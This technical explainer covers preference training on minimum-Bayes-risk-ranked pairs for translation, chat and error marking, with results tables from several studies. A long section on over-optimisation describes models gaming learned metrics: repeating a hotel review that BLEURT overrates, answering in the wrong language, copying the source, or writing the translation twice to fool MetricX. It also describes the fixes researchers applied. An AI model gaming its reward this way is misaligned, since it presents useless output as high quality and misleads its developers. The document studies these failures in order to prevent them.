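In the shop example, B ("The shop opens at six") has the highest expected utility, 0.672, and A ("The shop shuts at six") has the lowest, 0.44. If B is the preferred output and A the rejected one, the margin starts at zero and the loss at log 2, or about 0.69. The next table shows the effect of one training step of size 1 on the raw scores, with β = 1. It also shows the same step for B paired with C, and the earlier result of copying B.

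| Output | Before | Copy B | DPO, B over A | DPO, B over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The shop shuts at six" | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| B: "The shop opens at six" | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| C: "The store opens at six" | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| D: "The shop opens at 6 o'clock" | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Training with B preferred to A raises the margin to 1.17 and lowers the loss to 0.27. A loses half its probability, while C and D, which are also correct, keep theirs. Both sentences in the pair begin with "The shop", so their gradients cancel at "shop" and the model learns nothing about "shop" versus "store". Most of the change is in the probabilities of "opens" and "shuts", where the meanings differ. Training the model to copy B would raise the probability of every word in B, including choices that don't affect the meaning, such as "shop" over "store".

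When the training pair prefers B to C, the step does damage. C loses more than half its probability, although its expected utility is only 0.004 below B's, and the probability of the mistranslation A hardly changes. The DPO loss has no term for the size of the utility gap, so a pair with a trivial difference starts with the same weight as a pair with a serious one.

This departs from the theory behind the loss. Under the Bradley–Terry model, with expected utilities as rewards, B would beat A only 56% of the time, because σ(0.232) is 0.56. An MBR ranking makes B the winner every time, so a larger margin always lowers the loss. DPO on MBR pairs therefore need not converge to the KL-penalised optimum, and the result also depends on the learning rate and on when training stops.

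The loss also depends only on how the probabilities of the two outputs change relative to each other. If B's probability fell from 0.26 to 0.13 while A's fell from 0.30 to 0.05, the loss would be 0.29, nearly as low as after the step in the table, although the model would be half as likely to write B. The lost probability could go to texts that the metric has never scored.

### Teaching a model its own MBR ranking

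Yang and colleagues tested the method on BLOOMZ, an open multilingual language model with 7.1 billion parameters, and on BLOOMZ-mt, a version finetuned for translation. The prompt contained two example translations. For each source sentence, the model generated 8 to 32 samples at a temperature of 0.7, and MBR with BLEURT ranked them. The source sentences came from earlier test and validation sets, but the researchers did not train on the human translations in those sets. Training took one pass over the pairs on two A100 GPUs.

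The table gives results for BLOOMZ-mt translating Chinese into English on the WMT 2021 test set. The finetuned model learned from rankings of only eight samples per sentence.

| Method | BLEURT | COMET-22 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 60.3 | 77.0 | 16.4 |
| MBR decoding, 8 samples | 61.6 | 77.6 | 13.5 |
| MBR decoding, 32 samples | 63.4 | 78.3 | 14.3 |
| DPO on MBR pairs, then beam search | 63.9 | 78.7 | 18.0 |

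After training, a single beam search with the finetuned model matched or slightly beat MBR decoding with 32 samples from the original model. The finetuned BLOOMZ-mt was tested on six test sets for translation between English and Chinese or French, in both directions. It had a higher COMET score than 32-sample MBR decoding on all six and a higher BLEURT score on four.

The BLEU scores are more surprising, because MBR decoding lowered BLEU on all six test sets and DPO raised it on all six. This may be because MBR decoding has to return one of the random samples, including any odd wording, while the finetuned model can search for a probable output. Neither COMET nor BLEU influenced the ranking, although COMET is related to BLEURT. Yang and colleagues did not run a human evaluation.

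On three of the four Chinese test sets, DPO without human translations gave BLOOMZ-mt higher BLEURT and COMET scores than supervised finetuning on human translations did. The supervised model scored 3.8 to 8 points higher on BLEU, so the model seems to have learned different things from the two kinds of training.

Applying DPO to the supervised model worked for Chinese but failed for French-to-English translation. BLEU fell from 44.2 to 27.3 and COMET from 86.6 to 83.4, because the model kept writing after it should have stopped. MBR decoding had barely raised COMET there, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the MBR ranking gave DPO little to learn from. Before building pairs from MBR scores, a developer can check for this problem by testing whether MBR decoding clearly improves the model's translations.

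### Which pairs to choose

A ranking of 32 candidates contains 496 possible pairs. Yang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing among them:

- **Best and worst** pairs the top candidate with the bottom one, which gives one pair per input.
- **Best, middle and worst** pairs the top candidate with the middle one and the middle one with the bottom one.
- **Consecutive pairs** takes first over second, second over third, and so on, which gives 31 pairs from 32 candidates.
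- **Consecutive pairs with a stride** skips some of the ranking, taking first over third and third over fifth, for instance.

The table gives BLEURT scores on the same Chinese–English test set. The strides were 2, 4 and 8 for the three sample sizes, which leaves three pairs per sentence in each case. Yang and colleagues label these results BLOOMZ, but the scores match those given elsewhere for BLOOMZ-mt, which scored 60.3 before training.

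| Pairs | 8 samples | 16 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst | 63.3 | 63.9 | 63.9 |
| Best, middle and worst | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| Consecutive | 62.5 | 62.4 | 60.4 |
| Consecutive with a stride | 62.3 | 63.5 | 62.9 |

Using all consecutive pairs took the most training and gave the worst result at 16 and 32 samples. With 32 samples, it removed almost the entire gain. Yang and colleagues had introduced the stride so that DPO would not have to learn to distinguish translations of similar rank, and the shop example shows why learning to do so is a problem. Its ranking is B, C, D, A, so the consecutive pairs are B over C, C over D and D over A. Only the last pair separates a right translation from a wrong one. The other two have utility gaps of 0.004 and 0.008, which a different set of samples could easily reverse. Drawing more candidates narrows the gaps between neighbors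 in the ranking, so a larger share of the pairs have gaps this small.

Training on consecutive pairs may also push the model too far. Margins add up along the ranking, so a margin of 1 for each of 31 consecutive pairs implies a margin of 31 between the best and worst candidates. With β = 0.7, the value in the main experiments, the odds of the best candidate over the worst would have to grow by a factor of about 10¹⁹. They would only have to grow by a factor of about 4 if the margin of 1 applied to the best and worst alone. One pass of training may not get near the larger factor, but the loss pushes the model toward it.

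Work on other kinds of preference data has reached similar conclusions. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares the best problem-solving strategy with each alternative, so that the model isn't trained to rank the poor ones against each other. *Clear Preferences Leave Traces* (2025) keeps only pairs in which the starting model gives the two outputs clearly different probabilities per token, and finds that pairs with larger differences tend to have clearer preferences.

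The two texts in a pair can still look similar. In summarisation, *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) reports that very similar summaries help a model focus on subtle differences, and that removing pairs with contradictory labels improved the results. Sentences A and B are also similar, with four words in common, but differ greatly in utility. A useful pair differs reliably in quality, and if the wording is otherwise close, less of the training goes into irrelevant features.

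The best-and-worst scheme takes the least compute of the four and did about as well as any other. Later work on instruction following and error marking has mostly used it.

### Training on general instructions

Wu and colleagues used three rounds of DPO in their self-training on general instructions. They first trained the 7B and 13B Llama-2 models on 3,000 prompts from UltraChat, a collection of conversations written by GPT-3.5. Each model then generated 12 answers to each of 3,000 new prompts. Prometheus-2-7B scored every answer against the others, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a pair for DPO. Each round used new prompts and answers from the latest model. Because the pairs stay fixed within a round, later rounds let the model learn from mistakes it still makes.

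For comparison, they built preference pairs from best-of-N scores, using Prometheus without a reference. They also trained the starting models on UltraChat answers to 12,000 prompts, the same total number of prompts used to train the other models. The AlpacaEval scores are again win rates in percent. The MT-Bench scores cover only the first turn of each conversation because the models were trained on single turns.

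| Model | AlpacaEval, 7B | AlpacaEval, 13B | MT-Bench, 7B | MT-Bench, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, greedy search | 5.18 | 8.24 | 5.43 | 5.85 |
| Starting model, MBR decoding | 9.99 | 13.6 | 5.78 | 6.31 |
| 12,000 GPT-3.5 answers | 6.35 | 9.40 | 5.55 | 6.26 |
| DPO, best-of-N pairs, round 3 | 6.40 | 12.8 | 5.88 | 6.56 |
| DPO, MBR pairs, round 1 | 5.68 | 10.8 | 5.78 | 6.48 |
| DPO, MBR pairs, round 2 | 7.22 | 13.9 | 6.11 | 6.73 |
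| DPO, MBR pairs, round 3 | 8.86 | 15.3 | 6.14 | 6.75 |
| Copying MBR outputs, round 3 | 6.48 | – | 5.51 | – |

Three rounds of preference training on MBR pairs raised the AlpacaEval score by 3.7 points for the 7B model and 7.1 points for the 13B model. With greedy search, the trained models outperformed their untrained versions with MBR decoding in three of four comparisons. The exception was the 7B model on AlpacaEval, which recovered about three quarters of the gain from MBR decoding. Training on their own ranked answers also improved the models more than training on GPT-3.5's answers to the same number of prompts. Participants in a small human study favoured the trained 13B model.

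After one round, best-of-N pairs were about as good as MBR pairs on AlpacaEval (5.78 and 10.3 for the two sizes), but MBR pairs did better later. Wu and colleagues attribute this advantage to MBR's better selection of outputs at decoding time. Ties on Prometheus's five-point scale may also contribute, because they make the choice of best-of-N pairs partly arbitrary. MBR averages scores, which breaks many of these ties.

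The comparison might differ with another scorer. Starling-RM-7B is a reward model, a network trained to give each answer a single continuous score without a reference. In decoding, best-of-N with Starling improved MT-Bench by an average of 0.34 over greedy search, compared with 0.28 for MBR with Prometheus. Wu and colleagues did not train on pairs from Starling, so their results favour MBR pairs only when both methods use the same judge.

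The utility metric had a large effect. Training on pairs ranked by MBR with ROUGE-1 gave no substantial improvement, and performance fell in the third round, even though MBR decoding with ROUGE-1 had helped the official chat models. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, which may be good enough to avoid an odd answer but too crude to train on repeatedly.

Three rounds of training with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a judge from the model's own family, raised Llama-3-8B's MT-Bench score from 6.70 to 7.52, compared with 7.55 when Prometheus was the judge. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that models could improve themselves through MBR. However, the developer had already instruction-tuned the Llama judge, so it supplied knowledge that the starting model lacked.

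The choice of pairs again mattered little. When the pairs included the middle-ranked answer as well as the best and worst, the 7B model scored 8.88 instead of 8.86 on AlpacaEval and 5.97 instead of 6.14 on MT-Bench.

### Longer answers and weaker gains in reasoning

Answers grew longer in every round of DPO on MBR pairs, but only slightly longer with best-of-N pairs or when the model was trained to copy MBR outputs. Prometheus may have given higher scores to more detailed answers, since the outputs chosen with it by MBR at decoding time were also somewhat longer than greedy outputs. Copying used the same kind of selected answer, so the larger increase under DPO may have come from the contrast with rejected answers.

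Length alone doesn't explain the AlpacaEval gains, because the benchmark corrects for length and picking the longest sample at decoding time lowered the score. But longer answers take more time to generate, which offsets a little of the computation that training saves.

The gains were largest in writing and smaller in reasoning. On mathematical questions, the 7B model did not improve and the 13B model got worse. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the training prompts. In a sample of 1,000, GPT-4o classified only one as mathematics and one as a puzzle.

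Lack of data probably isn't the whole explanation. Coding was well represented in training, with 6.3% of the prompts compared with 6.7% in AlpacaEval, but it improved less than writing did. MBR decoding had shown the same pattern without any training, so a shortage of correct answers or a weak judge may also limit the preference pairs. The estimates for mathematics are rough because AlpacaEval has only about 26 math questions.

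The training left other abilities almost unchanged. Both models stayed within about one point of their starting scores on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, including the multiple-choice MMLU.

### Whether bad examples help

Training the model to copy the MBR outputs was much less effective than DPO. The 7B model peaked at 6.75 on AlpacaEval after two rounds and ended at 6.48, compared with 8.86 for DPO. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model benefits most from contrasting its best outputs with its worst.

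DPO might well work better than copying the best answer. The model wrote that answer itself, in its usual style, so copying it mostly reinforces existing habits. A rejected answer shows a mistake the model makes, and DPO lowers the probability of that mistake directly, whereas copying lowers it only along with everything else the model didn't select. When the best and rejected answers share a habit, such as opening with a summary of the question, their gradients partly cancel, as they did for "The shop".

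The evidence for this is limited, even though the gap is large. Wu and colleagues tested copying only on the 7B model, and the two methods used different learning rates and numbers of passes over the data. In translation, student models learned well by copying outputs, especially from a stronger teacher. An experiment on marking translation errors found no advantage for DPO.

### Marking errors in translations

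An LLM can evaluate a translation by listing the passages that contain errors and labelling each error major or minor. This method, called error span detection, tells a translator more than a single score does. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats the list of errors as the output and uses MBR to choose among many such lists.

This required a new utility metric. The standard measure, F1, compares the characters marked in two lists. If one list is empty, F1 is zero for any list that contains an error, however small. The researchers' alternative, SoftF1, gives each character a severity of 1 for a major error, 0.5 for a minor one and 0 otherwise. It then adds up the differences between the two lists, d, and computes

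$$P = 1 - \frac{d}{L + s_1}, \qquad R = 1 - \frac{d}{L + s_2}, \qquad \text{SoftF1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here L is the length of the translation, and s₁ and s₂ are the total severities of the two lists. Suppose a translation has 20 characters, one list is empty and the other marks four characters as an error. SoftF1 is 0.90 if the error is minor and 0.82 if it is major, while F1 is zero in both cases. With F1 as the utility, mild and severe criticisms therefore get the same score against an empty list among the pseudo-references.

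Llama-3.3-70B generated 256 lists for each of about 110,000 translations, and the best and worst lists formed a pair for DPO. *Is Human Annotation Necessary?* (Lyu, Song and Qu, 2026) later used a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and repeated the process for up to three rounds. It compared DPO with supervised finetuning and Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from outputs individually labelled good or bad instead of from pairs. It also included models finetuned on human error annotations for the same translations.

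The table gives results on the WMT 2024 metrics task for three language pairs. The system and segment columns show agreement with human rankings at each level. The SoftF1 column compares the marked errors with those that professional annotators marked.

| Model and method | System | Segment | SoftF1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, greedy search | 0.820 | 0.567 | 0.922 |
| Llama, MBR decoding with 256 samples | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.932 |
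| Llama, DPO on MBR pairs | 0.857 | 0.572 | 0.938 |
| Qwen, no training | 0.851 | 0.518 | 0.874 |
| Qwen, supervised on human annotations | 0.826 | 0.571 | 0.915 |
| Qwen, supervised on MBR outputs, round 2 | 0.862 | 0.564 | 0.939 |
| Qwen, DPO on MBR pairs, round 2 | 0.860 | 0.571 | 0.932 |
| Qwen, KTO on MBR outputs, round 2 | 0.864 | 0.573 | 0.933 |

With Llama, greedy search after DPO matched full MBR decoding. With Qwen, training on the model's own consensus beat training on human annotations in system-level scores and SoftF1, and the two were about equal on single segments. SoftF1 is biased towards the MBR-trained models because it was also the MBR utility. The system-level scores are better evidence, and standard F1 is too, to some extent. Standard F1 rose from 0.396 to 0.535 with KTO, compared with 0.472 for the best model trained on human annotations.

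The three training methods performed about equally well, and Lyu and colleagues recommend supervised finetuning because it takes the least compute. DPO does not always help. When they used the human annotation as the preferred output and the model's greedy output as the rejected one, the system-level score was 0.673, far below the 0.826 from supervised finetuning on the same annotations. Human annotations can differ from model outputs in many ways unrelated to quality, and DPO may learn those differences instead. MBR pairs avoid this problem because both outputs come from the same model.

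The task may explain why contrast mattered less here than in chat. A list of errors is short and has a fixed format, so a model that copies good lists has few irrelevant details to pick up. Chat answers can be good or bad in many ways, and a single good answer doesn't show which of its features make it good.

Training also made the Qwen model less harsh. Its ratio of major to minor errors fell from 1.02 to 0.63 after two rounds of KTO, close to the human annotators' 0.58, although SoftF1 does not favor minor errors over major ones. Severe criticisms tended to appear in only a few of the 256 lists, so lists containing them scored poorly against the others. The model still marked too many errors overall, about 35,600 compared with the annotators' 24,500.

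The third round brought no general improvement. With supervised finetuning, agreement on single segments fell from 0.564 to 0.530, although SoftF1 stayed at 0.939. After two rounds of KTO, the variance of the utility scores had already dropped by a factor of about 150, which means that the model's lists had become nearly interchangeable. Even the best and worst of 256 candidates were then too similar to make a good preference pair, which is also the problem with pairing consecutive candidates. Training all the Qwen models took about ten weeks on 48 H200 GPUs, and roughly 70% of that time went to generating candidates.

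## How a model learns to exploit a learned metric

When a model is trained repeatedly on a metric, its score can keep rising while the quality the metric is meant to measure stalls or falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. It happens because selecting outputs by score also picks outputs that the metric overrates, and training then teaches the model whatever those outputs have in common.

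### How selection picks up errors

Suppose the metric's score S for an output is the sum of its true quality Q and an error E. Among the samples for one input, let Q and E be independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so S has variance 2. The highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.07 for N = 32 and 2.83 for N = 256. Multiplying by √2, the standard deviation of S, gives the average score of the highest-scoring candidate, which is 2.9 points above the average sample with 32 candidates and 4.0 with 256.

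Only half of that advantage comes from quality, because Q and E have the same distribution and contribute equally, on average, to a high total. Error accounts for about 1.5 of the 2.9 points with 32 samples, and 2.0 of the 4.0 with 256. If the error has variance v instead of 1, its share is v/(1 + v). If its variance were a quarter that of quality, error would still account for a fifth of the advantage.

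More samples always help in this model, because the half of the advantage that is real keeps growing. Quality falls only if some bad outputs get extremely high scores. Suppose one sample in 1,000 is an exploit with a true quality of −3 and a metric score of 10, which is high enough that it is selected whenever it is sampled.

| Samples | Metric advantage without exploits | True quality without exploits | Inputs where an exploit wins | True quality with exploits |
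|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.4% | 0.71 |
| 32 | 2.93 | 1.46 | 3.2% | 1.32 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 23% | 0.87 |

When a model exploits the metric, quality rises at first and then falls as the number of samples grows. In *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) observed the same pattern in best-of-N decoding. They trained small reward models on 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 human preferences and graded the selected answers with a larger reward model trained on 9,600. The grades rose and then fell, in some cases from 32 samples onwards. They also cite an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, about the rate at which real annotators disagree, and best-of-N got worse beyond 16 samples.

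A student can learn a metric's errors only if they follow a pattern. If the metric always overrates long sentences, for example, the selected outputs will tend to be long and the student will learn to write long sentences. Reinforcement learning adds feedback because the model samples again after each update. An exploit that receives a high reward becomes more likely, so it appears more often in later samples and is rewarded again.

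### What averaging over pseudo-references removes

MBR compares each candidate with many pseudo-references, which removes some of the error. We can split the score of candidate y against pseudo-reference r into three parts:

$$u(y, r_j) = Q(y) + b(y) + e(y, r_j)$$

Here b is the metric's bias for or against the candidate itself, and e is the error that arises from comparing it with one particular reference. The average over N pseudo-references is

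$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} u(y, r_j) = Q(y) + b(y) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e(y, r_j)$$

If the errors in the last term are independent, averaging divides their variance by N. The bias b stays the same however many pseudo-references there are.

For example, suppose the error variance of 1 splits equally between b and e. Averaging over 32 pseudo-references reduces the error variance from 1 to about 0.52, and the share of the selected output's advantage that comes from error falls from a half to about a third. The real gain from choosing among 32 candidates rises from 1.46 to 1.68. Averaging doesn't help if all the error is bias for the candidate (b).

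A modest bias in the metric can change which sentence MBR selects. In the shop example, the expected utility of "The shop opens at six" is 0.232 higher than that of "The shop shuts at six". If a metric adds 0.24 to the score whenever "The shop shuts at six" is the candidate, MBR will select that wrong sentence, and more samples will make the choice more certain. This calculation leaves out errors that the samples share.

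### How far a KL penalty helps

At the optimum derived earlier, training with a KL penalty multiplies each output's probability by exp(S/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. For the normally distributed scores above, this raises the average score from 0 to 2/β, and half of the increase is again error. The penalty therefore reduces real gains and ordinary errors in the same proportion.

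It affects exploits much more strongly because their scores are so high. The next table applies the formula to the same example, in which the model starts with one exploit per 1,000 outputs.

| β | Exploits among outputs | Average metric score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.3% | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 1.1% | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 10% | 1.9 | 0.14 |
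| 1 | 89% | 9.1 | −2.6 |

Weakening the penalty from β = 4 to β = 2 triples the metric's score while true quality falls. A developer who saw only the score would keep weakening the penalty.

Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on a real model, training BLOOMZ-mt with DPO at five values of β. They ranked eight samples per sentence with BLEURT and trained on consecutive pairs with a stride of 2. The scores are for the same Chinese–English test set as before.

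| β | BLEURT | COMET-22 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.3 | 77.0 | 16.4 |
| 0.1 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 64.8 | 73.5 | 11.8 |
| 0.5 | 64.0 | 76.1 | 14.3 |
| 0.7 | 63.3 | 77.7 | 16.4 |
| 0.9 | 61.8 | 77.9 | 17.6 |

With β = 0.1, BLEURT rose by 4.2 points, but COMET fell by 5.7 and BLEU by 6.5. With β = 0.7, BLEURT and COMET improved and BLEU did not change. The strongest penalty gave the best COMET and BLEU scores and the smallest gain in BLEURT. Choosing β by BLEURT alone would have selected β = 0.3, where COMET was 3.5 points below the untrained model's score.

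The divergence between the metrics suggests over-optimisation, but there is no human evaluation to confirm it. Yang and colleagues noticed repetitive outputs at low values of β and thought BLEU and COMET penalised these heavily. They call this anecdotal and give no count. If they are right, BLEURT penalised the repetition too little.

Yang and colleagues still used BLEURT as their main measure of quality, because of the 2022 Google study where human experts preferred MBR translations. That evidence applies less well to a finetuned model, because MBR decoding can only choose among texts the original model writes, while training can make the model write texts it would almost never have written, such as long repetitions.

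A stronger penalty is therefore a useful safeguard, but it gives up some of the real improvement and doesn't correct the metric. A developer also needs a quality measure other than the training metric to set the penalty's strength.

### Using the same metric twice

A model that has already been finetuned toward a metric can perform worse when the same metric is also used to choose its outputs. Finkelstein and colleagues tested this by applying MBR decoding and QE reranking to English–German models that they had already finetuned. The table gives Comet20 scores. The models in the last four rows were trained on human translations before MBR or QE finetuning.

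| Training outputs | Inputs | Beam search | One random sample | MBR decoding | QE reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own MBR | 30,000 | 58.02 | 57.69 | 55.21 | 60.03 |
| Own QE | 30,000 | 59.63 | 55.91 | 60.32 | 60.13 |
| Own MBR | 200,000 | 61.49 | 57.80 | 59.35 | 61.62 |
| Own QE | 200,000 | 61.11 | 57.14 | 61.15 | 60.92 |
| PaLM-2 MBR | 200,000 | 63.62 | 58.92 | 62.30 | 63.05 |
| PaLM-2 QE | 200,000 | 62.35 | 56.22 | 61.76 | 60.56 |

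Before finetuning, MBR decoding raised the base model's score by 1.56 points over beam search. After one round of MBR finetuning on 30,000 inputs, MBR decoding lowered the score by 2.81 points. It also scored worse than a single random sample, so by this measure BLEURT was selecting worse-than-average translations.

All six models scored better with the selection method that was not used in their training, so MBR-finetuned models did better with QE reranking and QE-finetuned models did better with MBR decoding. Finkelstein and colleagues conclude that using one method for both finetuning and selection overfits to its metric. This may be because, as in the simple model above, finetuning moves a language model towards outputs that the metric overrates, and selecting by the same metric then picks the most overrated of those.

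Comet20 and BLEURT were trained on the same human ratings, so a bias they share would have made MBR decoding look better than it was. This makes the results for the MBR-finetuned models more convincing, although Comet20 is the only measure in this comparison.

Finkelstein and colleagues also tried a second round of QE finetuning, in which the finetuned model generated new candidates for the same 30,000 inputs. Comet20 fell from 59.63 to 58.06, close to the 57.79 of the model before any finetuning, and MetricX-XXL fell from 81.25 to 80.48. The drop in Comet20 looks like over-optimisation, but MetricX-XXL is the reference-based version of the metric that selected the training outputs, so it should have risen if the model had simply learned to exploit that metric. The score from the selection metric, MetricX-XXL-QE, might still have risen, but the published results don't include it. Reusing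 the same inputs could also have caused the decline.

QE reranking of PaLM-2's outputs is a clearer example, although it involves selection without training. Compared with greedy search, reranking raised MetricX-XXL from 83.59 to 84.29 in German and from 85.56 to 86.37 in Japanese, but Comet20 fell by 2.4 points in German and 2.7 in Japanese. BLEURT hardly changed in German but fell by 1.3 points in Japanese.

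### Translations that score well against anything

So far, the evidence for over-optimisation is disagreement between metrics. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports failures that anyone can see by reading the outputs. The paper used minimum risk training with human translations as references, so this was not MBR finetuning. But BLEURT was one of the metrics, and the models were small translation systems much like those in the early MBR experiments.

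They first trained each model normally on 1.3 to 4.3 million sentence pairs. They then trained it to raise one metric, scoring 12 beam search candidates per sentence, and kept the version with the highest score on that metric. The table shows how scores changed from their values before minimum risk training when the metric was BLEURT. A fall of more than 100% means that a positive score became negative.

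| Direction | Training steps | BLEURT | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 5,750 | +15% | −435% | −100% |
| English to Chinese | 3,500 | +29% | −349% | −97% |
| English to Finnish | 1,400 | +2% | −8% | −51% |
| German to English | 100 | +0.4% | +3% | −1% |
| Chinese to English | 550 | +2% | +12% | −7% |
| Finnish to English | 250 | +0.3% | +1% | −4% |

The German model had largely stopped translating. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, it produced the same two sentences praising a hotel's location and staff, including the nonsense word "hilfehilfsbereit". For another 386, its output differed from this only in one capital letter. Together, these made up more than a third of its translations.

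BLEURT gave the hotel text high scores against unrelated references. The text scored 0.87 against "123", 0.90 against the letter "a", and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." BLEURT's lack of access to the source sentence can't explain these scores, because the references alone were enough to show that the text was wrong.

Yan and colleagues traced the hotel text to the model's training data, which contained many similar hotel reviews, so the model could easily produce such a sentence for an unrelated input. They suggest that BLEURT doesn't penalize the sentence because of its own training data, which comes from translation data and includes many artificial variations. An exploit requires the model to write the text at least occasionally and the metric to overrate it.

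BARTScore, another metric, had a different weakness. It scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, which favours text that is easy to generate. Training on BARTScore led a German-to-English model to translate many sentences as "Mallorca!" repeated over and over.

Models that translate into English did not collapse when trained on BLEURT. Their BLEURT scores peaked within 550 steps, so BLEURT may be more reliable in English, or training may have stopped before the models learned an exploit. Training on COMET caused no collapse in any of the six directions, but it lowered BLEU in all of them, by 15% for German. Freer translations could explain part of the drop.

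The hotel text is the clearest example of the bias b(y). It scores well against every reference, so averaging over pseudo-references would not remove the bias. If the text appeared among the candidates, MBR with BLEURT would probably select it.

Supervised MBR finetuning has some protection against this. A fixed teacher will almost never produce a hotel review as the translation of a news sentence, so the review is very unlikely to become a training target. Reinforcement learning and repeated rounds of self-training weaken that protection because the model that generates the candidates keeps changing, but they don't always lead to collapse. Ichihara and colleagues trained on agreement measured by BLEURT, without a KL penalty, and COMET scores rose.

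### Combining metrics

Yan and colleagues got rid of the hotel text by training on BLEURT together with another metric. They measured the variety of the translations by their entropy, which is highest when every sentence gets a different translation. The human translations of the German test set had an entropy of 11.55, the maximum for 3,003 sentences. The model trained only on BLEURT had an entropy of 6.58, about the same as if it had used 96 different sentences equally often. Adding either BERTScore or COMET to BLEURT raised the entropy to 11.55.

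Quality also appeared to improve. Training on BLEURT and COMET together raised COMET and another learned metric, UniTE, by about 14.5%, while BLEU and BERTScore stayed about the same. COMET's rise means little because COMET was part of the reward, but UniTE was not, so its rise is better evidence of improvement.

Averaging two metrics cancels some of their errors for the same reason that averaging over pseudo-references does. In the example with unit variances, averaging two metrics with independent errors reduces the error's share of the selected output's advantage from a half to a third. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the share falls only to 47%. Yan and colleagues found that metrics built on the same pretrained language model tended to move together during training. BLEURT and BERTScore both use BERT, while COMET and UniTE use XLM-RoBERTa. Combining metrics from different families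 should therefore give more protection, although combining BLEURT and BERTScore was enough to stop the hotel text.

The ordinary next-token loss on human translations also worked as a second objective. With a weight of 0.4 or 0.6 on minimum risk training and the rest on the ordinary loss, word-matching metrics stayed stable and learned metrics rose. The combined objective trains the model to produce particular words as well as to raise a general score, but it needs a human translation for every input, which MBR finetuning is meant to avoid.

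Stopping early can also avoid a collapse. Near the start of minimum risk training with BLEURT, the German model had already improved on BLEURT, COMET and UniTE, though it scored somewhat lower on BLEU and BERTScore. It collapsed later, while its BLEURT score was still rising, so a developer would have needed another metric to know when to stop.

None of these methods can reveal a weakness that all the metrics share. Yan and colleagues note that they found the faults in BLEURT because its scores differed from those of other metrics. If every metric in a combination overrates the same kind of text, all the scores will rise together.

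### Quality estimation and the wrong language

Liu and colleagues trained with a QE metric rather than MBR, but their work shows how one weakness after another can appear as a developer repairs a reward. They used GRPO to improve translation between many languages, with MetricX-24 as the reward. MetricX scores run from −25 to 0, where 0 is best. The source texts came from news articles.

When MetricX was the only reward, LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a multilingual 8-billion-parameter model, learned to answer in the wrong language. It did so in 92% of its translations, up from 8% before training. MetricX measures whether a text matches the meaning of the source, but not whether it is in the requested language. In one example, a Korean translation of an English sentence scored −2.36 although the requested language was Chinese.

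Copying the source sentence is an even easier way to exploit the metric. Liu and colleagues report that some models learned to do this, and that the metric gives an exact copy a perfect score. A paraphrase in English also scored well, at −3.08. Another translation scored −2.05 despite adding a clause, not in the source, about athletes being able to concentrate on training without worrying about safety.

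The smallest model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, learned a stranger exploit, which was to write its translation twice. MetricX-24 can work with or without a human reference, and it joins the source, the translation and any reference into one piece of text. It therefore treated the second copy as a reference that matched the first perfectly. All the model's outputs in this early experiment repeated the translation, but the larger models never learned to do this.

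The KL penalty that Liu and colleagues used in training did not prevent these failures.

Their remedy, which they call WALAR, adds two checks:

$$R(x, y) = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if } y \text{ is in the wrong language} \\ \text{MetricX}(x, y) + 20\, F(x, y') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A separate program identifies the language of the output. F measures word alignment, which is how well the output's words correspond to the source's. It matches words with similar embeddings, then combines the share of output words that have a match in the source with the share of source words that have a match in the output. Additions lower the first share, and omissions lower the second.

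Word alignment introduced a new weakness, because a word copied from the source matches the source perfectly. Models could gain reward by leaving source words in the translation, and the language check did not reliably detect such mixtures. Liu and colleagues therefore used another program to find passages that were not in the target language and removed them before computing F. In the formula, y′ is the translation without those passages.

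The next table shows the effect of each part on LLaMAX. The scores are averages over translations from seven languages, such as Arabic and Swahili, into about a hundred others. spBLEU is a multilingual version of BLEU. The xCOMET scores use human references, and any output in the wrong language gets the lowest possible score. The lengths come from a separate token count, in which the human translations averaged 62 tokens.

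| Reward | spBLEU | xCOMET | Wrong language | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.73 | 65.73 | 8% | 83 |
| MetricX | 1.47 | 0.01 | 92% | 40 |
| MetricX and language check | 12.38 | 70.84 | 4% | 79 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 18.11 | 70.25 | 4% | 65 |

The language check almost eliminated the wrong-language exploit, but spBLEU stayed below its starting value because the model added material not in the source. A word-alignment check corrected this and brought the output length close to that of the human translations. xCOMET was slightly higher without the word-alignment check, so anyone relying on xCOMET would have wrongly left it out.

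The weight of 20 on word alignment was also a compromise. On a validation set, raising the weight from 0 to 20 improved spBLEU from 12.88 to 19.71, while the MetricX and xCOMET scores got slightly worse. At 25, all three scores were worse than at 20. Liu and colleagues chose the weight by spBLEU because it doesn't depend on a learned model and would be harder to exploit.

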